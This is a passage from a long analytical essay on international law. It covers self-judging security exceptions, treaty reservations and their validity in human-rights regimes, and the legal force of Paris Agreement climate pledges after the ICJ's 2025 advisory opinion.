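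The United States, which took part as a third party, argued that a panel has no legal standard by which to review a government's view of its own security. It read "which it considers" as governing the whole clause, including whether an emergency exists, so a panel could only record that a member had invoked the exception. That is close to what the ICJ did with Norway's claim in 1957. A practical argument for this reading is that much of the evidence on security is secret and trade panels have no expertise in it. But if each state could decide for itself whether the exception's conditions were met, the list of three circumstances would have no purpose.

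Later panels also held that they could review the exception and that a state is not the sole judge of its security claims. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained, and in December 2022 panels ruled for all four. The United States had pointed to excess production capacity worldwide, which the panels did not regard as an emergency in international relations. It said it would not remove the tariffs because of the rulings, and it appealed to the Appellate Body. Because that body had no members to hear the appeal, the United States could keep the rulings from becoming binding.

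### How much good faith can do

When a treaty lets a state decide for itself whether an exception applies, the state must still act in good faith. It must honestly believe that the exception applies and use it for its intended purpose. A judge can test this by asking for the state's reasons and checking whether they connect with what it did, without deciding whether its policy was wise.

A government can fail the test. After Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in 2017, a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ began copying the sports channels of the Qatari company beIN. In 2020, a WTO panel found that Saudi Arabia could keep beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers on security grounds, as part of its policy of ending contact with Qatar. But the panel found no plausible link between that policy and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates.

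The good-faith requirement is much less effective against a government that sincerely exaggerates a danger or is merely careful about how it explains itself. Lauterpacht recognized that, to tell an unreasonable claim from an arbitrary one, a court may have to examine the merits that the clause keeps from it. The *Traffic in Transit* panel reduced this problem by requiring more explanation the further a situation is from armed conflict. Russia could say little because the conflict was obvious, but a government that invokes security to protect its furniture makers, for example, would have to explain much more.

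All of this requires someone with the authority to question a state about its compliance. Otherwise, a state accused of bad faith can answer that its own view is the one that counts.

### What the sceptic can still say

A state's power to judge its own compliance weakens an obligation more than its power to write the commitment. The United States wrote its own entry on recreational services but could not afterwards decide what the entry meant. In *Norwegian Loans*, by contrast, a government could defeat the Court's jurisdiction by stating its opinion. The power to judge weakens an obligation most where the state's view is final and the subject is broad, and less where the clause sets some conditions that an outsider can check. Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement also require a distinction between writing and judging, because the law may limit a state's discretion even over what it writes.

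Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that self-written commitments achieve much. States that write their own commitments tend to leave out what they would mind giving up, and an impartial judge can hold them to what they wrote but cannot make them promise more. Downs and colleagues would call such commitments shallow. The WTO's appeal judges pointed to eight other schedules, among them those of Austria, Sweden and the European Communities, that appeared to exclude gambling expressly. The United States had drafted its schedule less carefully and was held to a commitment on gambling, which it then began to withdraw.

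A state can also regain the power to judge its own compliance indirectly. If it promises only "appropriate" measures under a treaty with no court, it will usually decide in practice whether it has complied, even though it has not formally reserved that decision. It can also rewrite the promise. Lauterpacht noted that India and South Africa had cancelled their earlier acceptances of the Court's jurisdiction to add a self-judging exception. The services agreement discourages this by making a member negotiate compensation before it withdraws a commitment. Where a state may amend its declaration freely and at any time, an outside judge can hold it only to the latest version.

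## Reservations: excluding parts of a treaty

A state has less freedom with a reservation than with a declaration that it can amend whenever it likes. It normally has to make the reservation in writing when it joins the treaty, and the other parties can then object. Under the International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), a non-binding restatement of the law, a state can add a reservation later only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it. It can usually withdraw a reservation at any time without anyone's consent.

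### From unanimous consent to object and purpose

Lawyers once treated a reservation much like a proposed change to a contract, valid only if every other party accepted it. If one refused, the state proposing it had to drop the reservation or stay out of the treaty. This rule kept the treaty the same for everyone but gave each party a veto over reservations.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 tested the rule. The Soviet Union and several of its allies signed with reservations, and some other governments objected. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, treated a reservation as accepted only once it was clear that no party objected. In November 1950 the General Assembly asked whether a state could join while keeping a reservation that some parties objected to.

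In *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), the International Court of Justice held by seven votes to five that a state could be a party to the convention even if another party objected to its reservation, provided that the reservation was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The majority reasoned that the parties had no individual advantages to trade, only a common interest in suppressing genocide. Because the drafters wanted as many states as possible to join, they could hardly have meant one objection to a minor reservation to shut a state out. But they could not have meant to sacrifice the treaty's aims to gain members, so the majority also rejected the claim that sovereignty entitles a state to attach any reservation it chooses.

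Each party was to apply the test "individually and from its own standpoint". One government might therefore regard the reserving state as a party while another did not. The majority admitted that this was a real disadvantage and trusted the parties to be guided by the treaty's aims. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo*, four of the five dissenting judges protested that the General Assembly had asked what the law was, not which system would be best. The majority thought that governments had objected to reservations too rarely for unanimity to have become a rule of law.

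### What the Vienna Convention allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties extended the 1951 test to treaties in general. Under Article 19, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only certain other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Article 20 treats silence as acceptance. A party has twelve months to object after it learns of the reservation, and a state that joins the treaty after those twelve months can object until the day it joins. An objection stops the treaty from applying between the two states only if the objecting state says definitely that it wants that result, which few governments have reason to do if they value the rest of the treaty.

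A reserving state becomes a party to the treaty once at least one other state accepts its reservation, and a government can accept by staying silent. Under the old rule, one objection could keep the reserving state out. However, every party must accept the reservation if a small group of states negotiated the treaty and it only makes sense if everyone applies all of it. If the treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation's competent body must accept the reservation.

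These rules cover only some of the statements that states make when joining a treaty. If a state announces that it will meet a treaty duty by different means that it considers equivalent, the International Law Commission treats the statement as a reservation, so other parties can object. The Commission does not treat a choice between provisions as a reservation when the treaty itself invites that choice, and the rules on objections then do not apply. The declarations that the AI convention requires about private companies probably count as choices of this kind.

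### One reservation among three states

Article 7 of a large hypothetical treaty on chemical accidents requires each party to warn the others within 24 hours of a spill into a shared river. State X joins with a reservation that allows 72 hours instead. State Y objects but does not oppose treaty relations with X. State Z does not object within twelve months.

| Pair of states | What each owes the other after a spill |
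|---|---|
| X and Z | A warning within 72 hours |
| X and Y | No agreed deadline, since neither 24 nor 72 hours applies |
| Y and Z | A warning within 24 hours |

Z's silence changes Z's duties as well as X's. If a factory in Z has a spill, Z may take up to 72 hours to warn X, although it must still warn Y within 24 hours.

Y has refused the 72-hour limit, but it cannot hold X to 24 hours because X never agreed to that. Article 21 of the Vienna Convention removes the provision between them "to the extent of the reservation", which here means the deadline. X and Y presumably still have to warn each other, but with no set deadline. By objecting, Y got a vaguer promise from X than Z got by staying silent. If X had excluded Article 7 altogether, objecting would have made no difference, because X would owe no warning to Y or Z and they would owe none to X. Y could refuse all treaty relations with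 X, but it would then lose everything else X had promised.

X does at least lose something by making its reservation, because it gets slower warnings from Z. A state that makes a reservation to a human-rights treaty usually loses nothing comparable. Suppose that X reserves the right to hold young offenders in adult prisons. Z must still keep its own young offenders out of adult prisons, because it owes that duty to people in Z, whatever X does. The International Law Commission accepts that the other parties' obligations stay the same in such cases. The reservation takes protection away from young prisoners in X, who have no right to object to it, while foreign governments that do have that right lose nothing by not using it.

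### When a reservation is invalid

If Article 19 bars a reservation, the Commission regards it as void, however many states have accepted it. Other parties, courts and treaty bodies (the expert committees that supervise human-rights treaties) may all assess whether a reservation is valid. A ruling by a court with jurisdiction binds the states in the dispute, but a treaty body's assessment has only as much legal effect as the document that contains it. If no court has jurisdiction, states can go on disagreeing about a reservation's validity for decades.

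Linderfalk points out in *A New Theory of the Effect of Invalid Treaty Reservations* that the Vienna Convention also leaves open what happens to a state whose reservation is invalid. If X's 72-hour limit is invalid, one view is that X never joined the treaty, because it agreed to join only on a condition that the law does not allow. Another is that X is a party but Article 7 does not bind it. The most demanding view for X is that a court should sever the reservation, meaning strike it out and hold X to 24 hours like everyone else. Linderfalk finds severance mainly in the practice of human-rights courts and treaty bodies.

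The leading example is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). A municipal police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration. Belilos argued that the board was part of the executive and so could not be an independent tribunal, and that no court could fully re-examine the facts. Switzerland relied on an "interpretative declaration" it had made on joining the European Convention on Human Rights, under which limited review by a court was enough. The judges ruled that the declaration was in fact a reservation, and held it invalid because it was too vague and did not identify the Swiss laws it was meant to protect. Switzerland plainly regarded itself as bound by the Convention with or without the declaration, so the judges applied the right to a fair hearing in full and found a violation.

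Severance was easy to justify there because Switzerland wanted to remain a party. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the same court severed a condition that the government called essential. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, complained that Turkish forces were keeping her from her land in northern Cyprus. Turkey had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for what it did within its own territory, and it argued that if this limit was invalid, so was its whole acceptance. The judges struck out the limit and kept the acceptance. They said Turkey had knowingly run the risk that the limit would be ruled invalid, because other governments had already challenged such limits. Lauterpacht, by contrast, had refused in 1957 to sever the self-judging exception from France's declaration.

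### General Comment 24 and its critics

The Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1994) argues that the Vienna Convention's system of objections does not suit human-rights treaties, in which states promise rights to individuals rather than exchange commitments with one another. Governments objected only occasionally, and often without giving a legal reason, so their silence did not show whether a reservation was compatible with the Covenant. The Committee concluded that it had to decide this itself. It added that an incompatible reservation would generally be severable, so the state would be bound by the whole Covenant without the reservation.

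Three large powers replied within a year. The United States' *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995) agreed that reservations should be specific and open to review, but insisted that its own were an integral part of its consent, so that if any proved ineffective, its whole ratification might be void. It also pointed out that the Covenant's drafters had deliberately not given the Committee power to make binding interpretations. The Committee maintained that no state could reserve the right to execute children, but the United States had reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before they turned eighteen.

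In its *Observations of States parties under article 40, paragraph 5, of the Covenant* (1995), France rejected severance completely. It argued that a reservation is a condition on a state's consent, so if the reservation is incompatible with the treaty, the consent fails and the state is not a party. It added that only the other parties could decide whether a reservation was incompatible, unless the treaty provided otherwise.

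In the United Kingdom's *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)*, the government accepted that the Human Rights Committee must form a view on a reservation to do its work, but denied that this view could bind anyone. It accepted that a state might in some cases lose its reservation and remain a party, but only if the part of the treaty it had refused also ceased to apply to it. Otherwise the state would owe duties it had expressly declined. The government warned that holding states to the whole treaty without their reservations would discourage others from joining and might drive out some existing parties.

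The argument from consent is strong, but under France's version, a single invalid reservation would deprive the people the treaty protects of every right in the Covenant. Governments have seldom argued that another state's reservation had this effect. According to the Human Rights Committee, some objecting states even made clear that they still regarded the Covenant as in force with the reserving state.

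The International Law Commission's 2011 guide offers a compromise. Under it, a state with an invalid reservation is presumed to be a party without the benefit of the reservation, unless the state has expressed a different intention or other evidence establishes one. The state may declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation, but should do so within twelve months if a treaty body has found the reservation invalid. A government that says nothing is therefore presumed to be bound in full. It can leave the treaty to avoid this, but it cannot legally keep both its membership and the invalid reservation. If only a treaty body has ruled against the reservation, however, the government may in practice reject the ruling and carry on.

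In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol that allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee, then rejoined with a reservation barring complaints from prisoners under sentence of death. The Committee held the reservation invalid in 1999 and agreed to consider one such prisoner's case. The British warning was right in this case at least, because the following year Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol again and everyone there lost the right to complain.

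### The case between Sudan and the United Arab Emirates

Some reservations leave a treaty's main duties in place and exclude only a court's jurisdiction over disputes about those duties. Article IX of the Genocide Convention allows any party to a dispute about the treaty to bring the dispute to the ICJ. When the United Arab Emirates joined in 2005, it made a reservation to that article. Neither Sudan, which had joined two years earlier, nor any other state objected.

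On 5 March 2025 Sudan brought a case against the Emirates. It alleged that the Emirates had supported the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that Sudan accused of systematically killing members of the Masalit people in West Darfur. Sudan asked for urgent measures to protect the Masalit while the case went on. Article IX was its only basis for the Court's jurisdiction, so it had to show that the reservation did not block the case.

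Sudan first argued that the reservation was vague. The Emirates had repeated most of Article IX's wording but left out the phrase about a state's responsibility for genocide, so Sudan said disputes over that responsibility might still go to court. If the reservation did cover those disputes, Sudan argued, it was incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, because judicial oversight is central to how the treaty works.

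The International Court of Justice, in *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), rejected both arguments. Article IX covers disputes "including" those about responsibility, so a reservation to the broader category covers them too. The reservation was valid because it excluded one method of settling disputes without changing the duties concerning genocide, and the Court had given effect to similar reservations before. On 5 May, two months after Sudan filed the case, the Court refused urgent measures by fourteen votes to two.

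The Court also voted nine to seven to remove the case from its list. Five judges who had agreed that the Court could not order urgent measures voted against the removal. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Manifest Lack of Justice?*, the Court had ended a case so early only twice before.

The judges never considered whether the Emirates had done what Sudan alleged. They stressed that a state must obey the Genocide Convention whether or not it accepts their jurisdiction, and that it remains responsible for any breach. The Emirates' obligation is therefore as strong as any other party's on the tests of legal force and content. It is weak on the test of outside judgment, because no party can use Article IX to bring the Emirates before the Court. The Emirates cannot use the article against other parties either.

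Whether the law should allow this is disputed. One defence is that many of the states that first joined the Genocide Convention made the same reservation, so the Court's role has always been optional in practice. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* replies that past reservations do not settle whether the law permits them, which depends on what Article IX contributes to the treaty's purpose. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee took a stricter view of its own treaty, treating supervision as part of the Covenant's object and purpose, so that no state could reserve the right not to report. The ICJ's position fits better with the rule that states must consent to being sued, but it allows a state to accept one of the gravest duties in international law and exclude the Court's jurisdiction in the same document.

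### Who reserves, who objects and who withdraws

Reservations to human-rights treaties are common. By November 1994, 46 of the 127 parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had made a total of 150 reservations. Some excluded particular rights, others kept domestic law supreme, and others limited the Human Rights Committee's powers.

A count like this treats narrow and sweeping exceptions as equal. Many parties to CEDAW, the UN convention on discrimination against women, have declined only the article that sends disputes to arbitration or the ICJ. But Saudi Arabia, which joined in 2000, said that it had no obligation to observe any term of the convention that conflicted with Islamic law. A reader of that reservation cannot tell which of the convention's duties Saudi Arabia has accepted.

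Researchers have mostly asked which states make reservations. *Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer 2007) compared the parties to six core human-rights treaties and found that liberal democracies filed more reservations, "understandings" and "declarations" combined. This is consistent with the view that reservations are a legitimate way for states that take treaties seriously to adapt them to their own law. If reservations were mainly a way to dodge commitments, liberal democracies should make fewer.

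In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) looked at the duties as well as the states, coding reservations to ten core treaties paragraph by paragraph. This coding can show whether a government objected to a vague aspiration or to a firm order to change its criminal law, which a state-level count cannot. States were more likely to reserve against demanding provisions, meaning strong and precise duties that require action at home. Governments seem to go through a treaty clause by clause and work out how burdensome each one would be.

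Hill (2016), in *Avoiding Obligation*, argues that reservations are simply attempts to escape duties where they would have consequences. Hill measured how well domestic law already protected civil and political rights and combined this with the likelihood that domestic courts would enforce a treaty. Reservations were more likely where the law fell short of the treaty's standards and the courts were strong enough to enforce them. McKibben and Western (2020), in *Reserved Ratification*, also trace reservations to domestic politics. Using records of human-rights treaties registered with the UN, they found that the kinds of reservation governments make vary with the domestic challenges that ratification would create for them.

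States object to reservations much less often than the number of doubtful ones would suggest. Eldredge and Shannon (2022), in *Social Power and the Politics of Reservations and Objections*, argue that a government considers how much social influence it has over the reserving state before it objects, because an objection from an influential state has more effect. This fits states' incentives, since an objection to a human-rights reservation rarely gives the objecting state a legal advantage and so makes sense mainly as a form of pressure.

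Such pressure can work. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* (Zvobgo 2024) examined nine core treaties and found that states withdrew reservations in response to pressure from other states and from treaty bodies during their periodic reviews. But if governments object mostly where they already have influence, the objections they make are the ones most likely to succeed, and the same objection from a distant or unfriendly state might achieve little. Domestic change can also lead a state to withdraw a reservation. Bulgaria withdrew its reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention in 1992, soon after communist rule ended there.

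### Serious commitment or an empty one

The United States gave the favourable interpretation of reservations in its reply to General Comment 24. A government that intends to carry out a treaty will check it against domestic law and enter reservations where it cannot or will not change conflicting laws, whereas a government that intends to ignore the treaty does not need to. Neumayer's finding that democracies enter more reservations fits this account, as does the tendency of governments to enter reservations to demanding obligations.

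The Human Rights Committee took a more pessimistic view. If a state reserves against every right that would require it to change its law, then "no real international rights or obligations have thus been accepted". Hill's results are equally consistent with this view, since he found reservations where the treaty would otherwise have had force.

The two readings have more in common than their supporters suggest. A conscientious government and an evasive one would both reserve against clauses that domestic judges would enforce and that domestic law did not yet meet, so statistics on who reserves, and where, cannot show which reading is right. Both readings also imply that the government expected the clause to constrain it, which suggests that treaties matter in countries with strong courts. But the government may already have satisfied the clauses it accepted. Its remaining commitment might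 then have zero depth in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it requires nothing the government would not have done without the treaty.

The British government replied that even a state that has changed nothing accepts international supervision of the rights its law already guarantees. A later government that tried to remove one of those rights would be breaking a treaty as well as changing a statute.

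It is harder to establish whether reserving states do worse. *The Three R's of CEDAW Commitment* (2024) describes the women's convention as having improved women's rights, but argues that states which ratify it with reservations are less likely to see improvement. This could be because the reservations weaken the treaty, or equally because governments that resist change are the ones that make reservations, which is the selection problem von Stein found in the IMF's records.

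The wording of a state's reservations is a better guide to how far the treaty binds it than their number. If a reservation names one article and one domestic law, outsiders can see what the state has refused, and its other duties remain clear. A reservation that puts the whole treaty below domestic law leaves no duty the state could plainly break, because the state can change that law whenever it likes. Even the United States, while defending its own reservations, called that kind neither appropriate nor lawful. Ratifying without reservations does not prove much either, since a state whose courts would never enforce the treaty has little reason to make any.

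## Nationally determined contributions: what the Paris Agreement requires

The Paris Agreement forbids reservations, so a state that joins has to accept every article. But each party writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), so a government that wants to promise little can ratify the whole treaty and put a weak target in its plan. A few paragraphs of Article 4 determine whether it is legally free to do so.

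### The wording of Article 4

Under Article 4(2), each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs "that it intends to achieve". Parties also "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of those plans. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or increasing what forests and other natural stores absorb. "Shall" marks a legal duty to prepare the plan and take measures, but not to hit the target, which a party only has to intend to achieve.

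Under Article 4(3), each new plan "will represent a progression" beyond the party's current one and "reflect its highest possible ambition". It will also reflect the party's "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", an established phrase in climate law meaning that every state shares responsibility for the problem but some should do more about it than others. The drafters wrote "will" here instead of "shall", and much of the later dispute is about that choice.

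Other paragraphs of Article 4 impose procedural duties. Article 4(8) requires each party to supply the information others need to understand its plan. Article 4(9) requires a plan every five years, informed by the global stocktake, a periodic review of the parties' collective progress. Article 4(13) requires each party to account for its plan accurately and completely, without counting any reduction twice.

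The common reading before 2025 was that a state was legally required to submit a plan but not to achieve it, and was free to choose what to put in it. On that reading, the imaginary State A, which pledged to emit the 90 units it would have emitted anyway, had met all the Agreement's requirements for its plan.

Large emitters defended this freedom before the International Court of Justice. Rajamani quotes China's written statement that nationally determined action is "the principal approach of addressing climate change". The United States argued that this approach should count as reasonable because almost every state had chosen it. Some governments said that the content of a plan was "self-defined", and some denied that even the second sentence of Article 4(2) was binding.

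### The Court's answer in 2025

The International Court of Justice rejected much of this in paragraphs 234 to 254 of its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change* (Burri, 2025) reports that the judges were unanimous on every point, after proceedings involving 98 states and 13 international organisations.

Few governments contested the opinion's starting point, that submitting a plan is an obligation of result, so a state that fails to prepare, communicate and maintain one is in breach. Registering the plan and accounting for it are also obligations of result. But the judges added that "mere formal" submission is not enough to comply with Article 4, because the plan's content also matters.

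They reached that view by turning to Article 4(3), because Article 4(2) sets no requirements for the content of a plan but does not grant unlimited freedom either. They read "will" in Article 4(3) as prescriptive, so a party's plans must become more demanding over time, and each must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the Agreement's temperature goal. For support they pointed to Article 3, which links each party's "ambitious efforts" to the Agreement's purpose, and to the duty to take account of the stocktake. In the first stocktake, in 2023, the parties recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions from 2019 levels by 43 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035.

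The judges also argued that the rules on transparency and accounting would be meaningless if states could put whatever they liked in their plans. This is one of their weaker arguments. Under a pledge-and-review design, states set their own commitments and then report on them to the others. Publication is useful even if states choose freely what to promise, because it lets other governments and voters see who has promised little.

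The Court concluded that a state's discretion over its plan is "limited". Each party must meet the "stringent" standard of due diligence for climate change when preparing its plan, so it has to do its utmost to make the plan reflect its highest possible ambition. What this requires depends on the state's historical emissions, level of development and national circumstances.

Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct. A state must take measures reasonably capable of meeting its target, including measures that govern private companies, but it does not guarantee that it will meet the target. State B, which pledged 70 units and emitted 75, is therefore not in breach just for missing its target. It would be in breach if it had adopted no measures that could have brought emissions down to 70, and arguably even if a recession had then reduced them to that level.

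The opinion is not binding, but the treaty duties it interprets are. A government therefore cannot dismiss those duties, though it can argue that the judges misread them. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (UN News, *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling*, 2026). The resolution welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" (IISD, *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*).

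### Which steps hold

Some of the most careful criticism of the Court's reasoning comes from Rajamani, who was on the winning side as counsel for Vanuatu, the Pacific island state whose diplomacy helped bring the question before the Court. Rajamani discloses this role and welcomes the result, so the doubts about how the judges reached it are harder to attribute to partisanship.

Reading "will" as imposing a duty is the weakest step. Eleven of the nineteen paragraphs of Article 4 contain "shall", and others contain "should", "may" or "can", so the negotiators chose their verbs with care. "Will" also appears in Articles 4(1) and 4(5), where it only expresses a prediction, such as that emissions in developing countries will take longer to peak. Rajamani concludes that Article 4(3) is a prediction that carries a strong expectation that parties will raise their ambition, but does not oblige them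 to.

Rajamani also doubts the judges' claim that formally submitting a contribution is not enough. They carried it over from their reading of the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which requires developed countries to adopt national policies and take corresponding measures. That duty is substantive, so it makes sense to assess the quality of the policies. It is harder to find a standard of quality in the first sentence of the Paris Agreement's Article 4(2), which creates a duty to submit a document.

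Article 2 sets the goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. The Court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal because the parties had emphasised it in conference decisions in 2021 and 2023, which it regarded as later agreements on what the treaty means. Rajamani replies that both decisions also reaffirmed the full range, as did the 2025 conference in Belém, held after the opinion. Under the Court's reading, a plan designed for 1.8°C of warming might satisfy the text of Article 2 but still fail the Court's standard. In a separate declaration, Judge Tladi gave a stronger reason for treating 1.5°C as primary. He argued that the Agreement ties its aims to science, and that on current science a main target of "well below 2°C" would undermine its purpose.

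Rajamani thinks the content standards have a firmer legal basis because they do not depend on the verb "will" alone. The judges also relied on the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which requires diligence in activities such as setting a climate target. Other tribunals had already taken a similar approach, including the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in 2024. If this reasoning is right, a government could win the argument about "will" and still have to justify a weak plan. But that duty would come largely from general international law, and the Paris Agreement would mainly supply the goal against which to measure the government's effort.

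### Whose plan falls short?

The Court held that all the plans "taken together" must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. This standard applies to the group, but each state writes and answers for its own plan. Suppose three states together emit 200 units and the total must fall by 43 percent, to 114.

| | State P | State Q | State R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
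| Pledged limit | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| Limit if each cuts by 43 percent | 57 | 34 | 23 | 114 |
| Limit if P must do more because of its past emissions | 34 | 50 | 30 | 114 |

The pledges exceed the safe total by 36 units. If every state owes the same percentage cut, all three plans are too weak. If P owes more because it grew rich on a century of coal, its plan accounts for the whole excess, and Q and R have promised exactly enough. The opinion lists factors for choosing between these rules but doesn't weight them.

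Readers disagree about which factors the opinion favours. Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) argues that the judges acknowledged historical responsibility but adjusted states' duties mainly to their present capabilities, and so intervened in a political compromise at the expense of poorer countries. Rajamani notes that the opinion's list of factors for judging plans includes historical emissions but does not name present capabilities. Rajamani also considers it significant that the judges used differentiated responsibility to adjust the standard of diligence, whereas Article 4(3) gives that principle the same status as progression and ambition.

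Some plans would still fail under any plausible rule. If a rich state with high emissions weakened its target without a change in its circumstances, its new plan would show neither progression nor its highest possible ambition. Most real plans probably fall in the wide range between that case and a plainly generous plan, where a government with competent lawyers can defend its plan.

### Ambiguity that negotiators wanted

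In a September 2025 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz raised a different objection, about the role of courts. They asked whether the opinion makes agreements harder to negotiate, and defended the ambiguity of the Paris text as deliberate. Governments that could not agree on whether the content of a plan should be binding could all accept "will", because each could interpret the word in its own way. If judges later settle such questions in favour of the stricter reading, governments may insist on weaker wording in the next agreement or stay out of it.

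Christina Voigt, a law professor who reads "highest possible ambition" as a standard of due diligence, takes the opposite view. At a webinar in August 2025, according to DevelopmentAid (2026), she praised the Court for interpreting the Agreement in light of its purpose despite the significant ambiguity the negotiations had left in it. A diligence standard makes the phrase usable without turning it into a number. A government would have to show that it had looked for the deepest cuts within its means and taken the science into account, and evidence can establish whether it did. An essay on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog likewise defends the opinion as a careful reading that disproved two extreme views: that the Agreement was worth nothing and that it contained only voluntary commitments.

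The defenders have the stronger argument about interpretation. The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation do not require a question to stay open just because the drafters wanted it open. But Bodansky and Biniaz worry about what happens afterwards, and the early signs are mixed. The international lawyer Lima argues that negotiators must now work "within law, not around it", but many negotiators do not seem to agree.

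The parties have discussed which "features" every plan should have for more than a decade, and did so again at their November 2026 conference in Antalya. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the small island states, among others, wanted plans that outsiders could quantify and compare. China, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that "it is up to Parties to determine the content of NDCs" and that the Court's opinion went far beyond the Paris Agreement. Egypt said that preparing a plan was a matter of national sovereignty. It added that nobody had defined what makes a plan "aligned" with 1.5°C, and that doing so would require working out each party's fair share, which is the difficulty with States P, Q and R. Near the end of the conference, various developing countries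 wanted to conclude the discussion in Antalya, while developed countries wanted to resume it in June 2027.

The parties were already deadlocked on this subject before the judges gave their opinion, so the opinion is not to blame. But it has not persuaded the governments that most wanted to keep their discretion.

### What reviewers may look at

The Paris Agreement's own institutions are unlikely to contradict a state that rejects the Court's reading. When the parties wrote the detailed rules for those institutions in 2018, they gave none of the institutions authority over the content of national plans, as Rajamani shows rule by rule.

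Scrutiny of a party's plan starts with what the party files. Along with the plan, it must explain why it considers the plan fair and ambitious. It gives this explanation in its own terms, and it must supply many of the listed details only "as applicable" to the kind of plan it has chosen.

Article 13 sets up a transparency framework under which each party reports every two years on its emissions and its progress towards its target, although the poorest countries and small island states may choose whether to do so. A team of technical experts reviews the report. They can say whether the information is clear and consistent, but the rules forbid them to make "political judgments" or to review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of the plan or of the measures taken to carry it out. The party then answers questions from other governments in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress",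 which covers how far the party has implemented and achieved its plan but not whether the plan was ambitious enough.

This lets outsiders examine a state's performance. If State B reports emissions of 75 against a limit of 70, the experts can check how it calculated the figure, and other governments can ask what went wrong. If State A reports meeting its limit of 90, the experts will confirm that it succeeded.

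The process is also slow. Parties' first reports were due by the end of 2024. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) shows that by 10 July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties with a firm duty to report had done so, experts had carried out 84 reviews, and 49 parties had faced questions from their peers. Second reports are due at the end of 2026, before most parties have answered questions about the first.

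The global stocktake assesses whether the world is on course to meet the Paris Agreement's goals, and in 2023 the parties concluded that it was not. But the stocktake considers only collective progress and may not single out any party. In the example above, it could report that the pledges were 36 units too high in total, but could not attribute the excess to any party.

### The 171 missing plans

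The Implementation and Compliance Committee, a body of experts, can take up the case of an individual party. Unlike its counterpart under the Kyoto Protocol, it cannot impose penalties, as the American climate-policy organisation C2ES explains. It can open a case on its own initiative only when a party has failed in certain procedural duties, such as submitting a plan or a mandatory report, and it cannot address the content of the plan or report. If expert reviews reveal "significant and persistent" inconsistencies in a party's reports, the committee can take them up only with that party's consent, and in July 2026 its members were still discussing how to recognise such inconsistencies.

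The parties had to submit new plans by 10 February 2025. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) records that 171 of the 195 parties had still not done so by 4 April, and that the committee opened a case on each of them. Another six had filed after the deadline but before the committee finished its meeting, so only 18 parties filed on time.

The committee then wrote to the governments concerned, asked what was delaying them and offered to connect them with sources of help. Those that answered mentioned late or insufficient funding, gaps in emissions data, slow internal approval, changes of government and armed conflict. Chayes and Chayes would expect causes of this sort, but they cannot explain every case. Only about 75 parties are among the poorest countries and small island states, so more than 90 of the 171 must have belonged to neither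 group.

| Date | Parties without a new plan |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 171 |
| 18 July 2025 | 163 |
| 2 October 2025 | 130 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 |

By the last of these dates, 149 of the 194 parties had filed. The committee may have led some of them to file sooner, but this is hard to tell because it wrote to every late party, leaving no comparison group. The fastest progress also came in the months around the Belém conference, when governments had other reasons to produce a plan.

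The UNFCCC report on the July 2026 meeting notes "with concern" that twelve parties still owing a plan or a report had never answered any of the committee's messages. The members could not agree on whether to name them. They decided to invite the twelve to a consultation at their next meeting, in September, and to discuss there whether the annual report should include the names. Publishing the names would reveal little beyond who had ignored the messages, because the public registry of plans already shows who has not filed.

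Even the duty to submit a plan is not fully defined. Article 4(2) requires "successive" plans, and UNFCCC reports that committee members disagree about what that means. Some think a new plan must run to a later date than the old one, while others would accept one that goes further in some other way. For "maintain", the committee chose a minimal test, which a party passes if the registry contains its own plan covering the present date. At a meeting in July 2025, it found that all 195 parties passed, including the 163 that still owed a new plan. Five days after that meeting ended, the International Court of Justice held in its opinion that merely formal maintenance of a plan is not enough. The committee has no power to apply that part of the opinion. Voigt, who had defended the opinion, was co-chairing the committee by 2026.

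### Article 4 on the first three tests

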